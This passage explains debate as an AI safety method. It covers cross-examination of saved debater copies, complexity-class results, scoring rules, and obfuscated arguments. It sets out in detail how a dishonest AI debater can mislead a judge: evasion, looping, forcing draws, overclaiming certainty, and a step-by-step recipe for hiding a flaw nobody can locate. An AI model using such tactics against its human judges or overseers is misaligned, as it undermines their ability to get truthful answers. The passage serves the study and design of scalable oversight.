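Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might use, and argue only by referring back to that list. She gave this up because nobody can write down a reply to every question a hostile opponent might ask. She mentioned the difficulty to Christiano, who discussed it with Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater who does not know what happened afterwards.

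### How cross-examination works

This idea became the rule the team called cross-examination. It was written for AI debaters, whose state a computer can save partway through a debate. Under the 2019 rules, it goes as follows:

1. A debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, saved immediately after they wrote it, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.
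3. The questioner can ask the same question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
4. The chosen question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note saying who answered.

The judge sees only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so the rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time. Barnes told Filan that the rule defines a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it.

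The prime debate shows the simplest use of cross-examination. Before objecting, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. This makes the claim that there are two such primes plainly false, and the honest debater challenges it. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the step from the two figures to the total.

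The questions work because the copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which step its answer will support. If it always chooses the same meaning, the honest debater challenges whichever step is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater keeps asking until two of them conflict. If the copy gives each of two answers half the time, the chance that ten answers all agree is 1 in 512. Judges have been told that exactly one debater is honest, so a clear contradiction can be enough to decide the debate.

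Barnes and colleagues worked through the iceberg argument in this way. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only to the volume of ice. They considered three possible responses:

- **Only the ice.** The honest debater quotes this answer and challenges the step to the water spilling over, because a larger volume of submerged ice doesn't imply a larger total.
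- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater quotes this answer and challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. If the air is part of the iceberg, that part does not sink but escapes.
- **Neither, or no clear answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question to meet the opponent's complaint. If the opponent still avoids it, the honest debater shows the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion.

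The last case is the weakest, since it depends on the judge being able to tell an evasive answer from a reasonable complaint about a bad question. Barnes and colleagues hoped that evasion would at least hurt the dishonest debater's case. If the dishonest debater is asked whether a claim $C$ is true and answers that $C$ is badly framed, they can hardly rely on $C$ later, because the opponent can quote the answer. A debater eventually has to make some specific claims to argue for anything.

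They called the broader argument "hand-wavy". One question can clear up the ambiguity in each of these examples, but the dangerous kind of ambiguity is too large for that. They believed that a dishonest strategy might still beat cross-examination, probably by mixing evasion with inconsistency.

Repeated questions also carry a risk for honest debaters, because the opponent can choose the worst answer. If an honest debater phrases one answer in twenty badly, ten questions will produce at least one bad answer about 40% of the time. A reader of the report asked whether honest debaters could look inconsistent when a term legitimately changes value, as when $x$ is 2 at first and 4 after someone squares it. The reader thought that showing the context would probably prevent this, but the judge has little context to work with.

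The team found two further uses for the rule. Debaters could question each other in advance to build a set of claims that both accept, which the judge can then treat as true. They could also make an opponent take a position on a question the opponent would rather avoid.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory gave the team another reason to expect trouble with ambiguity. Ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE but nothing beyond it, because the judge has to be able to read the transcript, so it cannot be very long. A computer could therefore work out who wins by trying every possible transcript in turn, using only about as much memory as one transcript fills.

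Debate can fail on harder problems, such as working out the final state of a computer that runs for $2^n$ steps and whose memory holds more than the judge could read in an entire debate. The computer's state is the contents of its memory at a given moment. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about the final state and supports it by describing the state at the start, halfway through and at the end. As with the primes, the honest debater has to find the half that contains the error and challenge it. But the descriptions must be short, so each one could fit a huge number of states.

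In the first round, the honest debater still needs only one question. Exactly one halfway state follows from the true start, and it must differ in at least one bit from the halfway state that would lead to the false ending. The honest debater asks for a bit where the two differ and uses the answer to decide which half to challenge.

After another round, this no longer works, because the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the start, and exponentially many others may fit some reading of the end, while none fits both. An honest debater who asks about one bit at a time would need far too many questions to find out which half is wrong.

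With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from the beginning of the debate about any bit of any state. That copy doesn't know which stretch is in dispute, so its answers cannot depend on it. Its most likely answers together make up a complete record of the computation,

$$S_0, S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_{2^n},$$

even though nobody has written the record down. The argument assumes that the honest debater, as a copy of the same system, knows what these answers would be. They can therefore find an error in the record and keep challenging the half that contains it, until the dispute is about a single step from $S_j$ to $S_{j+1}$.

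One step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater states them as recorded, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the early copy for that bit. Each answer is more likely than not to match the record, so at least one of ten answers will almost certainly contradict the dishonest debater.

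Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof, which may be exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. The 2020 post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* listed several proposals for training AI systems by the complexity class each could reach in theory, and placed debate with cross-examination two classes above ordinary debate. The class between them was EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

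Such rankings are weak evidence of what a real system could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. This leaves open whether actual models could carry out the protocols, and whether dishonest debaters would gain an advantage once both sides have limits. In the argument above, the honest debater has to know exponentially many answers and find an error among them. According to Barnes and Christiano, debaters with realistic limits can settle only problems in MA, the same class they can settle by writing out their whole case.

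Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) use the term cross-examination for their simpler procedure, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other names a faulty step. The written record prevents the first debater from changing the account later, so nobody needs a saved copy of the debater. But the transcript must be as long as the computation, which makes the procedure impossible for a computation of $2^n$ steps when $n$ is large. Questioning a saved copy also prevents the debater from changing the account, and it doesn't require a full transcript, provided that the copy's answers are predictable enough to serve as a record. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the 2020 version of cross-examination among the alternative protocols in its list of research problems on the theory of debate.

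### Imitating a saved copy with people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed two substitutes for its human debaters.

One is backtracking, which lets a debater who receives an unexpected cross-examination answer take the debate back to the round in which the opponent made the original statement. The opponent confirms what the statement means, and the two replay the debate from there. The debater who asked can now make different choices, and the opponent has to keep to the confirmed meaning. If a debate ends without backtracking, both players correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if they had committed to those answers at the start.

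Backtracking depends on good faith, because a player who expects to lose can keep the debate from ever ending by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. Even in good faith, a debate with many rounds and many ambiguous terms could take exponentially long to replay. The December 2020 version therefore asks debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they intend to answer. Barnes and colleagues found it acceptable to assume good faith because the human rules only had to imitate a mechanism that would work differently in machines.

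The other substitute replaces the saved copy with a teammate. A has a partner A*, and B has a partner B*. The partners leave the room while A and B debate. A and B can write notes about what they mean, which they can both see but the judge cannot.

If A suspects that B's answer depends on what has happened since the original statement, A can challenge it. B* comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to that statement, and answers the same question. A* then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer B* wrote. If the guess is correct, A's team wins the debate. An answer adjusted to suit the current argument should look different from one written without knowledge of it, so A* should guess correctly more than half the time. If B wrote clear notes and kept to them, the two answers should be hard to tell apart.

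In the simpler form that Barnes and Christiano describe, the teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the cross-examination questions. Debaters who want their teammates to answer correctly have a reason to write clear notes.

### How players could abuse team cross-examination

Readers of the first report soon found ways to exploit the team rules. A* has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even when the two answers are indistinguishable. The rules specify no penalty for a wrong guess. A dishonest team with only a 10% chance of persuading the judge could raise a groundless challenge, win half the time on the guess alone, and otherwise carry on with the debate. Its chance of winning would then be

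$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55.$$

Making the challenger lose the whole debate after a wrong guess only lowers the chance of winning by a blind guess to 50%, which is still five times the chance of winning by arguing honestly and leaving the decision to the judge. One reader noticed this problem. Another called it "a fatal flaw" and argued that a groundless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

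The challenge also passes information to A's teammate, A*, who was outside while A debated and now gets to read everything. The reader who had noticed the guessing problem pointed out that a team in difficulty could call a challenge just to bring its second player up to date, even if the rules ignored the result when both answers matched. Allowing only one challenge per debate would not solve this, because the dishonest team could use it early and leave the honest team without one.

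The reader who saw a fatal flaw in the guess suggested a version without the guess. A would ask a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B and B* would answer separately, and A would win if they disagreed. A* would no longer have to read the debate, so B could challenge A later. But the reader saw that A could ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that even an honest B and B* might well disagree. A dishonest team could then win without catching anyone in a lie.

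A dishonest pair could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the question for one of them could guard against this, so that one player has to say whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. This works only if the players can't tell which version is reversed. Alternatively, A could choose questions to which "yes" would damage B's case.

Yes-or-no questions also make some tricks harder to detect. In a word-guessing game, a cheat can change the secret word whenever someone gets close, as long as the new word fits all the earlier answers. B must write down a word if B* has to give it from B's notes, but if B* only has to say whether there is a word, B can leave the choice open and tell B* in the notes to pretend. Open answers, however, need someone to compare them sensibly. A* was useful for this, since B might write "dog" and B* "canine", which usually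 isn't a contradiction.

One reader also objected that B* might guess where the debate had gone and adjust the answer to match. The reader would have preferred to question B directly as soon as B seemed to be hiding behind an ambiguous term. The honest debater could then drop the current line of attack and start again on the other half of the argument. The reader thought this would be safer, though slower.

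### Problems that would remain with AI debaters

Most of these abuses come from using teammates and would disappear if debaters were machines that could be copied, but other weaknesses would remain. The iceberg and Turing-machine arguments both depend on the assumption that the honest debater can predict the dishonest one's answers. The team justified this assumption by saying that the two are copies of each other. A reader replied that if two copies of a person were racing to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on their own and know little about the other's.

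The answer in the discussion was that the two debaters would share internal calculations as well as a design. They could be two outputs of one running model, or one output that the developers consult twice. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it requires developers to build the debaters this way, and human experiments cannot test it.

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give matching answers, so that nobody can show a contradiction, but it also needs those answers to be unpredictable to the opponent, which is itself a copy. The researchers compared this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players think alike, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and nobody can communicate in secret. If a team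 settles on rock, the opponents can work this out and play paper. If its members choose at random, they will usually fail to match. Whatever a team does, some change would improve its chances, so a system trained on such a game might keep switching strategies instead of settling on honest answers.

The rule about meaning is also hard to apply to the question that starts the debate. Under the rule, a debater's statement means what a copy of its author would have said it meant, but the original question comes from a person outside the game. One reader gave the example of a person asking whether to eat whatever the debater thinks they should have for dinner. A copy of that person could not say whether this amounts to asking about potatoes, because that depends on what the debater thinks. One of the researchers replied that the rule seemed fairly satisfactory for questions that debaters write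 during a debate, but was less sure how to define the opening question, or whether its meaning could include facts that the person asking did not know.

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but gave no results comparing debates with and without it. They said they had not tested the team version with the guess. The December 2020 report describes backtracking and the simpler team version as solutions, but gives no outcomes for debates under either one. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team thought it had fixed ambiguity by changing the rules. The worked examples make this believable for honest players who cooperate, but they don't show that the rule holds against a practised liar who can give vague answers without looking evasive.

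Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination could give dishonest debaters new ways to delay a debate or create confusion until it ended in a draw, and a dishonest debater might not need more than a draw. They expected to find out whether this would happen only when people tried it.

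## Stalling and overclaiming certainty, and the scoring changes that make them costly

A dishonest debater who expects to lose can try to keep the debate from reaching the claim that would expose them. Recursion makes this possible because someone has to choose which disputed claim the debaters take up next, and a bad choice wastes the round.

### Choosing the next claim

In the prime example, Bob always picks the half of the range that contains Alice's error. The rules can't let the honest debater choose, because in training nobody knows which debater that is. The judge can't choose reliably either, because the judge doesn't know where the error is. Barnes told Filan to imagine two physicists discussing a problem he doesn't understand, each saying the other has made a mistake. She thought a judge who had to choose between them would be guessing every time. If an argument splits in two ten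 times and contains one error, a judge who guesses at each split will reach the error in one of 1,024 debates on average.

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which dispute the debate would follow, because an honest debater who wins even then should also win under a more favorable rule. An honest debater who has made no mistakes can still win, since they are on the right side of every challenged objection, whoever raised it. But the dishonest debater can pick the dispute that the judge will find hardest to follow. If the honest debater then loses, it is hard to tell whether the rest of the protocol failed or only the rule for choosing the dispute.

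Developers couldn't use this rule in training, where nobody assigns the roles. Barnes and Christiano therefore considered a rule that treats both debaters alike. Each debater proposes where to recurse, and one of the two proposals is chosen at random.

### Looping

Random choice allows a tactic that Barnes and Christiano call looping, in which the dishonest debater returns the debate to the same question whenever they have control. A debater who falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20 could ask how many primes there are up to 20 as a sub-question, perhaps in slightly different words. Each time the random choice favours the dishonest debater, the honest debater loses all the progress made since that question last came up.

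Suppose the honest debater needs $k$ choices in a row to get from the opening question to a claim the judge can check, and a fair coin decides who chooses. On average, the debate will take

$$2^{k+1} - 2$$

rounds. That is only 6 rounds if two steps are enough, but 2,046 rounds for ten steps. The hundred halvings needed for a range of $2^{100}$ numbers would take about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ rounds.

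A depth limit ends the loop but doesn't solve the problem. With ten steps to go and a limit of 20 rounds, the honest debater has about a 0.6% chance of getting the ten choices it needs in a row. Otherwise the debate stops at a question the judge can't answer, possibly the one it started with.

### Paying to recurse

The remedy was to have both debaters state, at the end of each round, whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one is willing, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random. If neither is, the debate ends.

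Barnes told Filan that an honest debater who knows the opponent has made a mistake can pay several times to trace it to a clearly wrong claim, then win back more than they spent. A dishonest debater facing an honest argument can also keep paying, but will never find a mistake that earns the money back. The payment works like a bet based on the debaters' knowledge of where the error is, which the judge has no way of knowing.

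Barnes and Christiano describe the deduction for each recursion only as small, but its size determines whether an honest debater should continue. Suppose a win is worth one point and a loss nothing, and the honest debater would lose if the debate stopped now but can win by recursing ten times. Continuing is worthwhile only if the deduction is less than 0.1 points per step. If it is higher, they do better to give up, and the wrong answer stands. A dishonest debater could exploit this by hiding the error under so many steps that the deductions for reaching it would exceed the value of a win. If reaching the error took a hundred steps, the deduction would have to be below 0.01 points per step for the honest debater to continue.

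If the points deduction is too small, a dishonest debater can again loop with almost no loss. At 0.001 points each time, they could send the debate back a hundred times and lose only a tenth of a point. They can lose even less by letting the honest debater take the deduction for nine of the ten steps and only then offering to take one themselves. If chance favours them, their one deduction undoes all nine of those steps.

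### Forcing a draw

A dishonest debater may be content with a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, a liar who can always force one does as well against an honest debater as an equally skilled honest opponent would, so training would not favor honesty.

Barnes told Filan that the payment was needed because a debater could otherwise recurse at any point on "some random, stupid question" that was bound to end in a draw. Debaters now have to pay for such a detour, and if the debate continues afterwards, the honest debater can pay to return to the real error.

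But this requires enough time to go back. Near a fixed deadline, one detour may be enough to force a draw. If a draw is worth half a point, a debater who is otherwise certain to lose gains from the detour as long as the penalty for it is less than half a point. For an honest debater with ten steps to go, even an eighth of a point per step would be too much. A small penalty therefore deters endless stalling much better than it deters a last-minute detour, unless the rules also make a draw worth very little.

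Some ways of forcing a draw don't depend on which branch is chosen. The dishonest debater can make an argument too long or confusing for the honest debater to find the flaw, and cross-examination might also allow delays.

In the protocol described in Anthropic's Fall 2023 update on debate research, the debaters and the judge share a single transcript, and the judge evaluates the whole argument instead of one crucial claim. The rules impose no tree of branches to choose from, so debaters can't loop back through one. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to resolve and perhaps others impossible. The rules also no longer force anyone to answer an objection. Instead, Anthropic relied on the debaters to learn what convinces the judge, and on the judge to learn which norms lead to accurate decisions.

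### Why winning is the wrong reward

Score deductions influence only debaters who care how large their score is. If only the higher total counts, a small deduction makes no difference unless it changes the winner. Rewarding only the win also encourages debaters to exaggerate their certainty.

Honest debaters often can't say for certain that a claim is true, because they may lack some of the facts or be unable to complete a long calculation. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted debaters to be able to state probabilities, but found that this doesn't work if the debater with the better answer simply wins.

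Suppose the debaters have to say how likely it is that a random 22-digit number is composite (not prime). About 2% of such numbers are prime, so the honest debater says 98%. The dishonest debater says 99.99%. A computer then tests a randomly drawn number, and the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome wins. The dishonest debater wins whenever the number is composite, which is 98% of the time. A system trained to win as often as possible would learn to claim near-certainty about anything more likely than not.

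### Scoring stated probabilities

Barnes and Christiano replaced win-or-lose scoring with a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Their rule uses KL distance, which they describe informally as the "amount of evidence for one debater over another". In the rule's logarithmic form, a debater who gives a probability $q$ that the number is composite scores $\ln q$ if it is and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is prime. Scores are measured in nats and are always zero or negative.

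| Outcome | Chance | Honest debater says 98% | Dishonest debater says 99.99% | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.98 | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| Prime | 0.02 | −3.912 | −9.210 | 5.298 |

The honest debater usually falls behind by a tiny amount, but gets far ahead when the number is prime. Their expected lead is

$$0.98 \times (-0.0201) + 0.02 \times 5.298 \approx 0.086 \text{ nats.}$$

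In a hundred such debates, the dishonest debater will on average gain about 2 nats from the 98 composite numbers and lose about 10.6 on the two primes. The loss is large because a prime is strong evidence for the honest forecast. The honest debater gave a prime a 2% chance and the dishonest debater gave it 0.01%, so a prime is 200 times as likely under the honest forecast, and the dishonest debater loses $\ln 200 \approx 5.298$ nats on each one.

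No other report would do better than 98%. If the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

and its slope, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only when $q = p$. A debater who understates their certainty also loses by it.

Honesty's advantage here comes entirely from rare outcomes, so honesty could be slow to learn. In a batch of 20 debates about such numbers, there is a 67% chance that no prime comes up, in which case the dishonest debater finishes ahead. Training would have to average over many debates before the expected lead of 0.086 stood out reliably.

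### When the judge settles the score

A computer can test whether a number is prime, but in most debates the score depends on the judge, so a proper scoring rule rewards debaters for predicting what the judge will decide. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a debater who honestly assigns a true claim a probability of 99.99% will lose by an average of 0.086 nats to an opponent who says 98%.

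Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem when they drew argument trees for the honest side of their physics puzzles. One tree already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was drawn. The debaters' largest disagreement over a leaf in that tree was between roughly 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano wrote that the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they called "probably unreasonable".

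The scoring rule shows where a figure like that comes from. Let the honest debater say 99.99%, the dishonest debater 96%, and let the judge's confidence $r$ take the place of the true chance. The honest debater comes out ahead only if

$$r \ln\frac{0.9999}{0.96} > (1-r)\ln\frac{0.04}{0.0001},$$

which requires $r$ to be above about 99.3%. A judge who is 97% sure of a true claim would favour the dishonest debater, although most people would call that being convinced. The scoring rule removes the reward for exaggeration, but it makes the result depend on small differences in confidence that a layperson can hardly judge.

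### Answers that depend on each other

Sometimes the honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true but doesn't know which one is false. Imagine a coin under one of two cups. The dishonest debater argues that there is no coin, because

- $A$: it is not under the left cup, and
- $B$: it is not under the right cup.

The honest debater knows there is a coin but not where it is. If asked about each claim separately, they can only give each a probability of 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the coin might well give the same answers. A judge who treated the answers as independent would also assign a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to both claims being true together, which the honest debater knows is impossible.

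Barnes and Christiano changed what the later answer means. When one debater writes several questions, both debaters answer each of them on the assumption that the writer's own answers to the earlier ones are correct. The dishonest debater has said that the coin is not under the left cup. Granting that, it must be under the right one, so the honest debater gives $B$ a probability of 0. Together, the two answers now express what they know:

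$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = 0.5 \times 0 = 0.$$

Before, the honest debater could only express doubt about each cup. Now the debate can take $A$ as given and move to $B$, on which the debaters disagree completely.

Conditioning also suits logarithmic scoring. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so adding the score for $A$ to the score for $B$ given $A$ is the same as scoring a single forecast about both. Suppose the dishonest debater gives each claim 99%. The honest debater gives $A$ 50% and $B$, given $A$, 1% instead of 0%, because reporting 0% would risk an infinite loss if the judge made a mistake.

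If the coin is under the left cup, $A$ is false and the honest debater leads by 3.91 nats. $B$ isn't scored, because it was conditional on $A$. If the coin is under the right cup, the honest debater loses 0.68 nats on $A$ but gains 4.60 on $B$, and again leads by 3.91. If the honest debater had answered 50% to each claim separately, the lead would have been 3.23 nats.

The judge still has to believe that the argument contains an error, and the honest debater's reasons for thinking so may come from outside the argument. Conditioning on there being an error also doesn't reveal where it is. This makes little difference when the error could be in only two places, but an argument can have a great many.

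### How much of this people tried

Barnes and Christiano's latest rules for debates between AI systems, as of December 2020, combined the payments, scoring rule and conditioning with the earlier changes. For the combination to work, the payments have to be small compared with the differences in score that the scoring rule produces. Suppose an honest debater must recurse ten times to correct a claimed probability from 99.99% to 98%, and stopping early would leave both debaters level. The honest debater can expect to gain 0.086 nats from the correction, so the payment for each step must be less than 0.0086 nats. A payment small enough for disputes over plainly false claims could still make it pointless to challenge a slight exaggeration.

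The clearest account of how people actually debated is of the 2019 version, in which the dishonest debater chose the branch. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* described the rules as "somewhat complicated" and listed a few probability and statistics puzzles alongside the physics questions. It predicted that honest debaters would win only if they understood their answer and had practised. Barnes and Christiano present solutions to looping, false certainty and dependent answers, but give no results comparing debates with and without the new scoring. They wrote the scoring rule for systems trained to maximise expected score, and people who play a few debates may still care mainly about winning.

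## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Paying to choose a branch helps an honest debater only if they know which branch contains the mistake. When Barnes played both sides of the puzzle about water squirting from two pipes, she did not know which branch contained it.

According to Barnes and colleagues, she believed at the time that without friction, the water from both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. A good argument for the wrong answer would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. But the dishonest side's argument involved no such loss. It used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, as long as its height stays the same. This suggested that the pressure was higher in one pipe than in the other, and higher pressure makes water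 squirt further.

The Bernoulli principle assumes that the water loses no energy, and Barnes was confident that both pipes would then squirt equally far. So she was pretty sure the argument contained a mistake, but as the honest debater she couldn't say which step was wrong.

She could have hoped the judge would find the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. But the judge would then have had to compare two whole arguments, and the team wanted each debate to be decided by one very small claim. Under the 2019 rules, a judge accepted an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

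One person played both sides, so the honest debater knew everything the dishonest one knew, as would be roughly true of two copies of an AI system. This didn't help the honest debater, because the dishonest one didn't know where the mistake was either.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and it meets three conditions:

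- A small number of flawed steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a debater who explores it in any simple way, such as picking branches at random, is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Judges cannot reject every argument like this without also rejecting honest ones. An honest argument may depend on so many steps being correct that a few mistakes would ruin it, and it may be too large for anyone to check fully. The dishonest debater can then claim that it contains a flaw they cannot find.

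In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater considers safe enough to trust and the other doesn't. The judge learns very little from checking a step, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This is easy when the argument is a one-page proof. Barnes and Christiano's definition therefore also requires that the honest debater can't do this. The claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The honest debater may also know it is true from having seen many similar cases, but be unable to turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

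The dishonest debater's gain depends on how the rules treat flaws that nobody finds. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can do no better than guess at random. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) write that the dishonest debater needs only a modest amount of computation, while the honest one has to solve an intractable problem to win.

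Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate can require more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano claimed to add only the observation that, in debates between people in ordinary language, a dishonest debater could often create such a situation and make it hard to distinguish from honest play.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method that works without knowing whether the answer one has to defend is true:

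1. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is correct, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support the answer if one could assume it.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of these two claims in the same way, and keep going.

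Suppose the answer is wrong. If the honest debater disputes the sub-claim, it has an even chance of being true, and then the dishonest debater only has to defend the truth. If the honest debater disputes the implication instead, the dishonest debater may assume the sub-claim. It has an even chance of being false, and a false assumption makes it much easier to reach a false conclusion.

An example in formal logic makes this exact. Let $F$ be the false claim. The dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

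- (1) $A$
- (2) $A \Rightarrow F$

In logic, an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so claim (2) is false if $A$ is true. If $A$ is false, claim (2) is true and claim (1) is false. Exactly one of the claims is wrong, but identifying it requires knowing whether $A$ is true.

To defend claim (1), the dishonest debater picks another such statement, $B$, and claims:

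- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$

To defend claim (2), they pick a statement $C$ and claim:

- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

Anyone who accepts both claims in a pair has to accept the claim they support. But one of the four is always false:

| $A$ | Statement that matters next | False leaf |
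|---|---|---|
| False | $B$ is true | (1.1) |
| False | $B$ is false | (1.2) |
| True | $C$ is true | (2.1) |
| True | $C$ is false | (2.2) |

In the top row, $A$ is false and $B$ is true. Claim (1.1) is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Claim (1.2) is true because its premise, (1.1), is false. Both claims under (2) are true because their conclusion, $A \Rightarrow F$, is true when $A$ is false. The other rows work similarly. If each statement independently has a 50% chance of being true, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

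The dishonest debater can repeat this at any depth. To defend any claim $X$, they pick a new statement $Y$ and claim that $Y \Rightarrow X$ and that $(Y \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. If $X$ is true, both of these are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false. Splitting a claim therefore never adds a second false leaf and never removes the one that is there. At depth $d$, the tree has $2^d$ leaves and one of them is false. An honest debater who picks a branch at random each time reaches it with probability

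$$\frac{1}{2^d}, \quad \text{which is } \frac{1}{1024} \text{ for } d = 10.$$

The debaters were supposed to choose branches better than a guessing judge would, but here they can't.

### Why the earlier rule changes fail

Barnes and Christiano wrote that their latest rules, which included every remedy they had found for the other tactics, did not solve this problem. The logic example shows why.

Honest debaters have little reason to give up score for a choice they can only make at random, and the scoring rule doesn't make up for this. At the bottom of a ten-level tree, the honest debater thinks the leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, so reports a 99.90% chance that it is true. If the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the honest debater's expected lead is about 0.00135 nats, compared with 0.086 in the 22-digit number example. Ten recursions would be worthwhile only if each reduced the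 honest debater's score by less than 0.000135 nats.

Conditional answers look more promising, but they require the honest debater to keep granting doubtful statements. The honest debater can give $A$ a probability of 50%, then say that $A \Rightarrow F$ is certainly false if $A$ is true. The debaters now disagree completely about $A \Rightarrow F$, and the next round can be about that. The dishonest debater then splits this claim too, and the honest debater has to grant another statement to reach the next complete disagreement.

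After ten such rounds, the honest debater is certain that the last claim is false if the ten earlier claims are all true. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024, one of those ten is the false one. The judge then has to decide what would follow from assumptions that can't all be true. This is an extreme version of what Barnes and Christiano say happens under their general method, where a debater who may assume false claims can easily use them to defend another.

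Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what a claim means, but an obfuscated argument can be flawed without any change in meaning, and the earlier copy of the debater being questioned doesn't know where the flaw is either.

### Prime factors and rough counts

Nobody would use formulas like these to argue about physics, but Barnes and Christiano also give a more natural example, about RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. Finding these primes is extremely hard, but a computer can quickly establish that they exist, using tests that show a number is composite without finding its factors.

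The honest debater reports the result of such a test and proves that the test is reliable, first by showing that a certain lemma is true and then by showing that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it, so it must be prime. "No factor below $X$" is the kind of sub-claim the general method requires. It is certainly true if the number is prime, and with a well-chosen $X$ it has about an even chance of being true if the number is composite.

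(For this to work, both steps should cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. One of its prime factors is smaller than the square root and the other is larger, so if the steps covered all numbers, the honest debater would know at least one of them to be false.)

The honest debater can reply that one of the steps must be wrong, but can't say which. If the honest debater could choose the right half every time, about a thousand choices would reveal the factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the reliability proof must contain a mistake somewhere. If the debaters keep expanding both arguments, they end up at a step that one calls correct and the other calls almost certainly correct.

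To tell these cases apart, the judge would have to check enough of the honest proof to be sure that it has no mistakes. But a judge with enough time for that wouldn't need a complicated debate, because both debaters could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this particular example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in the proof are much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof has none. A reader asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest argument. When Barnes discussed the example with Filan, she agreed that the proof would not be very long. The example is worrying only if the honest argument is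 also very long, and Barnes and Christiano noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem in a formal model. The debaters can consult an oracle, an imaginary source that answers certain questions in one step and represents the shortcuts an AI system has learned. The oracle can also return "don't know". A dishonest debater who gets this response to every sub-question can still write down definite answers. If only one is wrong, an opponent with the same oracle can't tell which. In the factoring example, the dishonest debater can divide the range into a huge number of intervals and claim that none contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, but the opponent would have to check every interval to find them.

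Barnes and colleagues had already shown with a counting example that a liar can hide a flaw without a cryptographic problem. Suppose the debaters can count exactly in short intervals but only estimate in longer ones, and both happen to know that one long interval contains 1,000 items. The dishonest debater claims it contains 1,008. This debater's estimates for the two halves are 497 and 501, which total 10 less than the claim, so they add 5 to each and claim 502 and 506.

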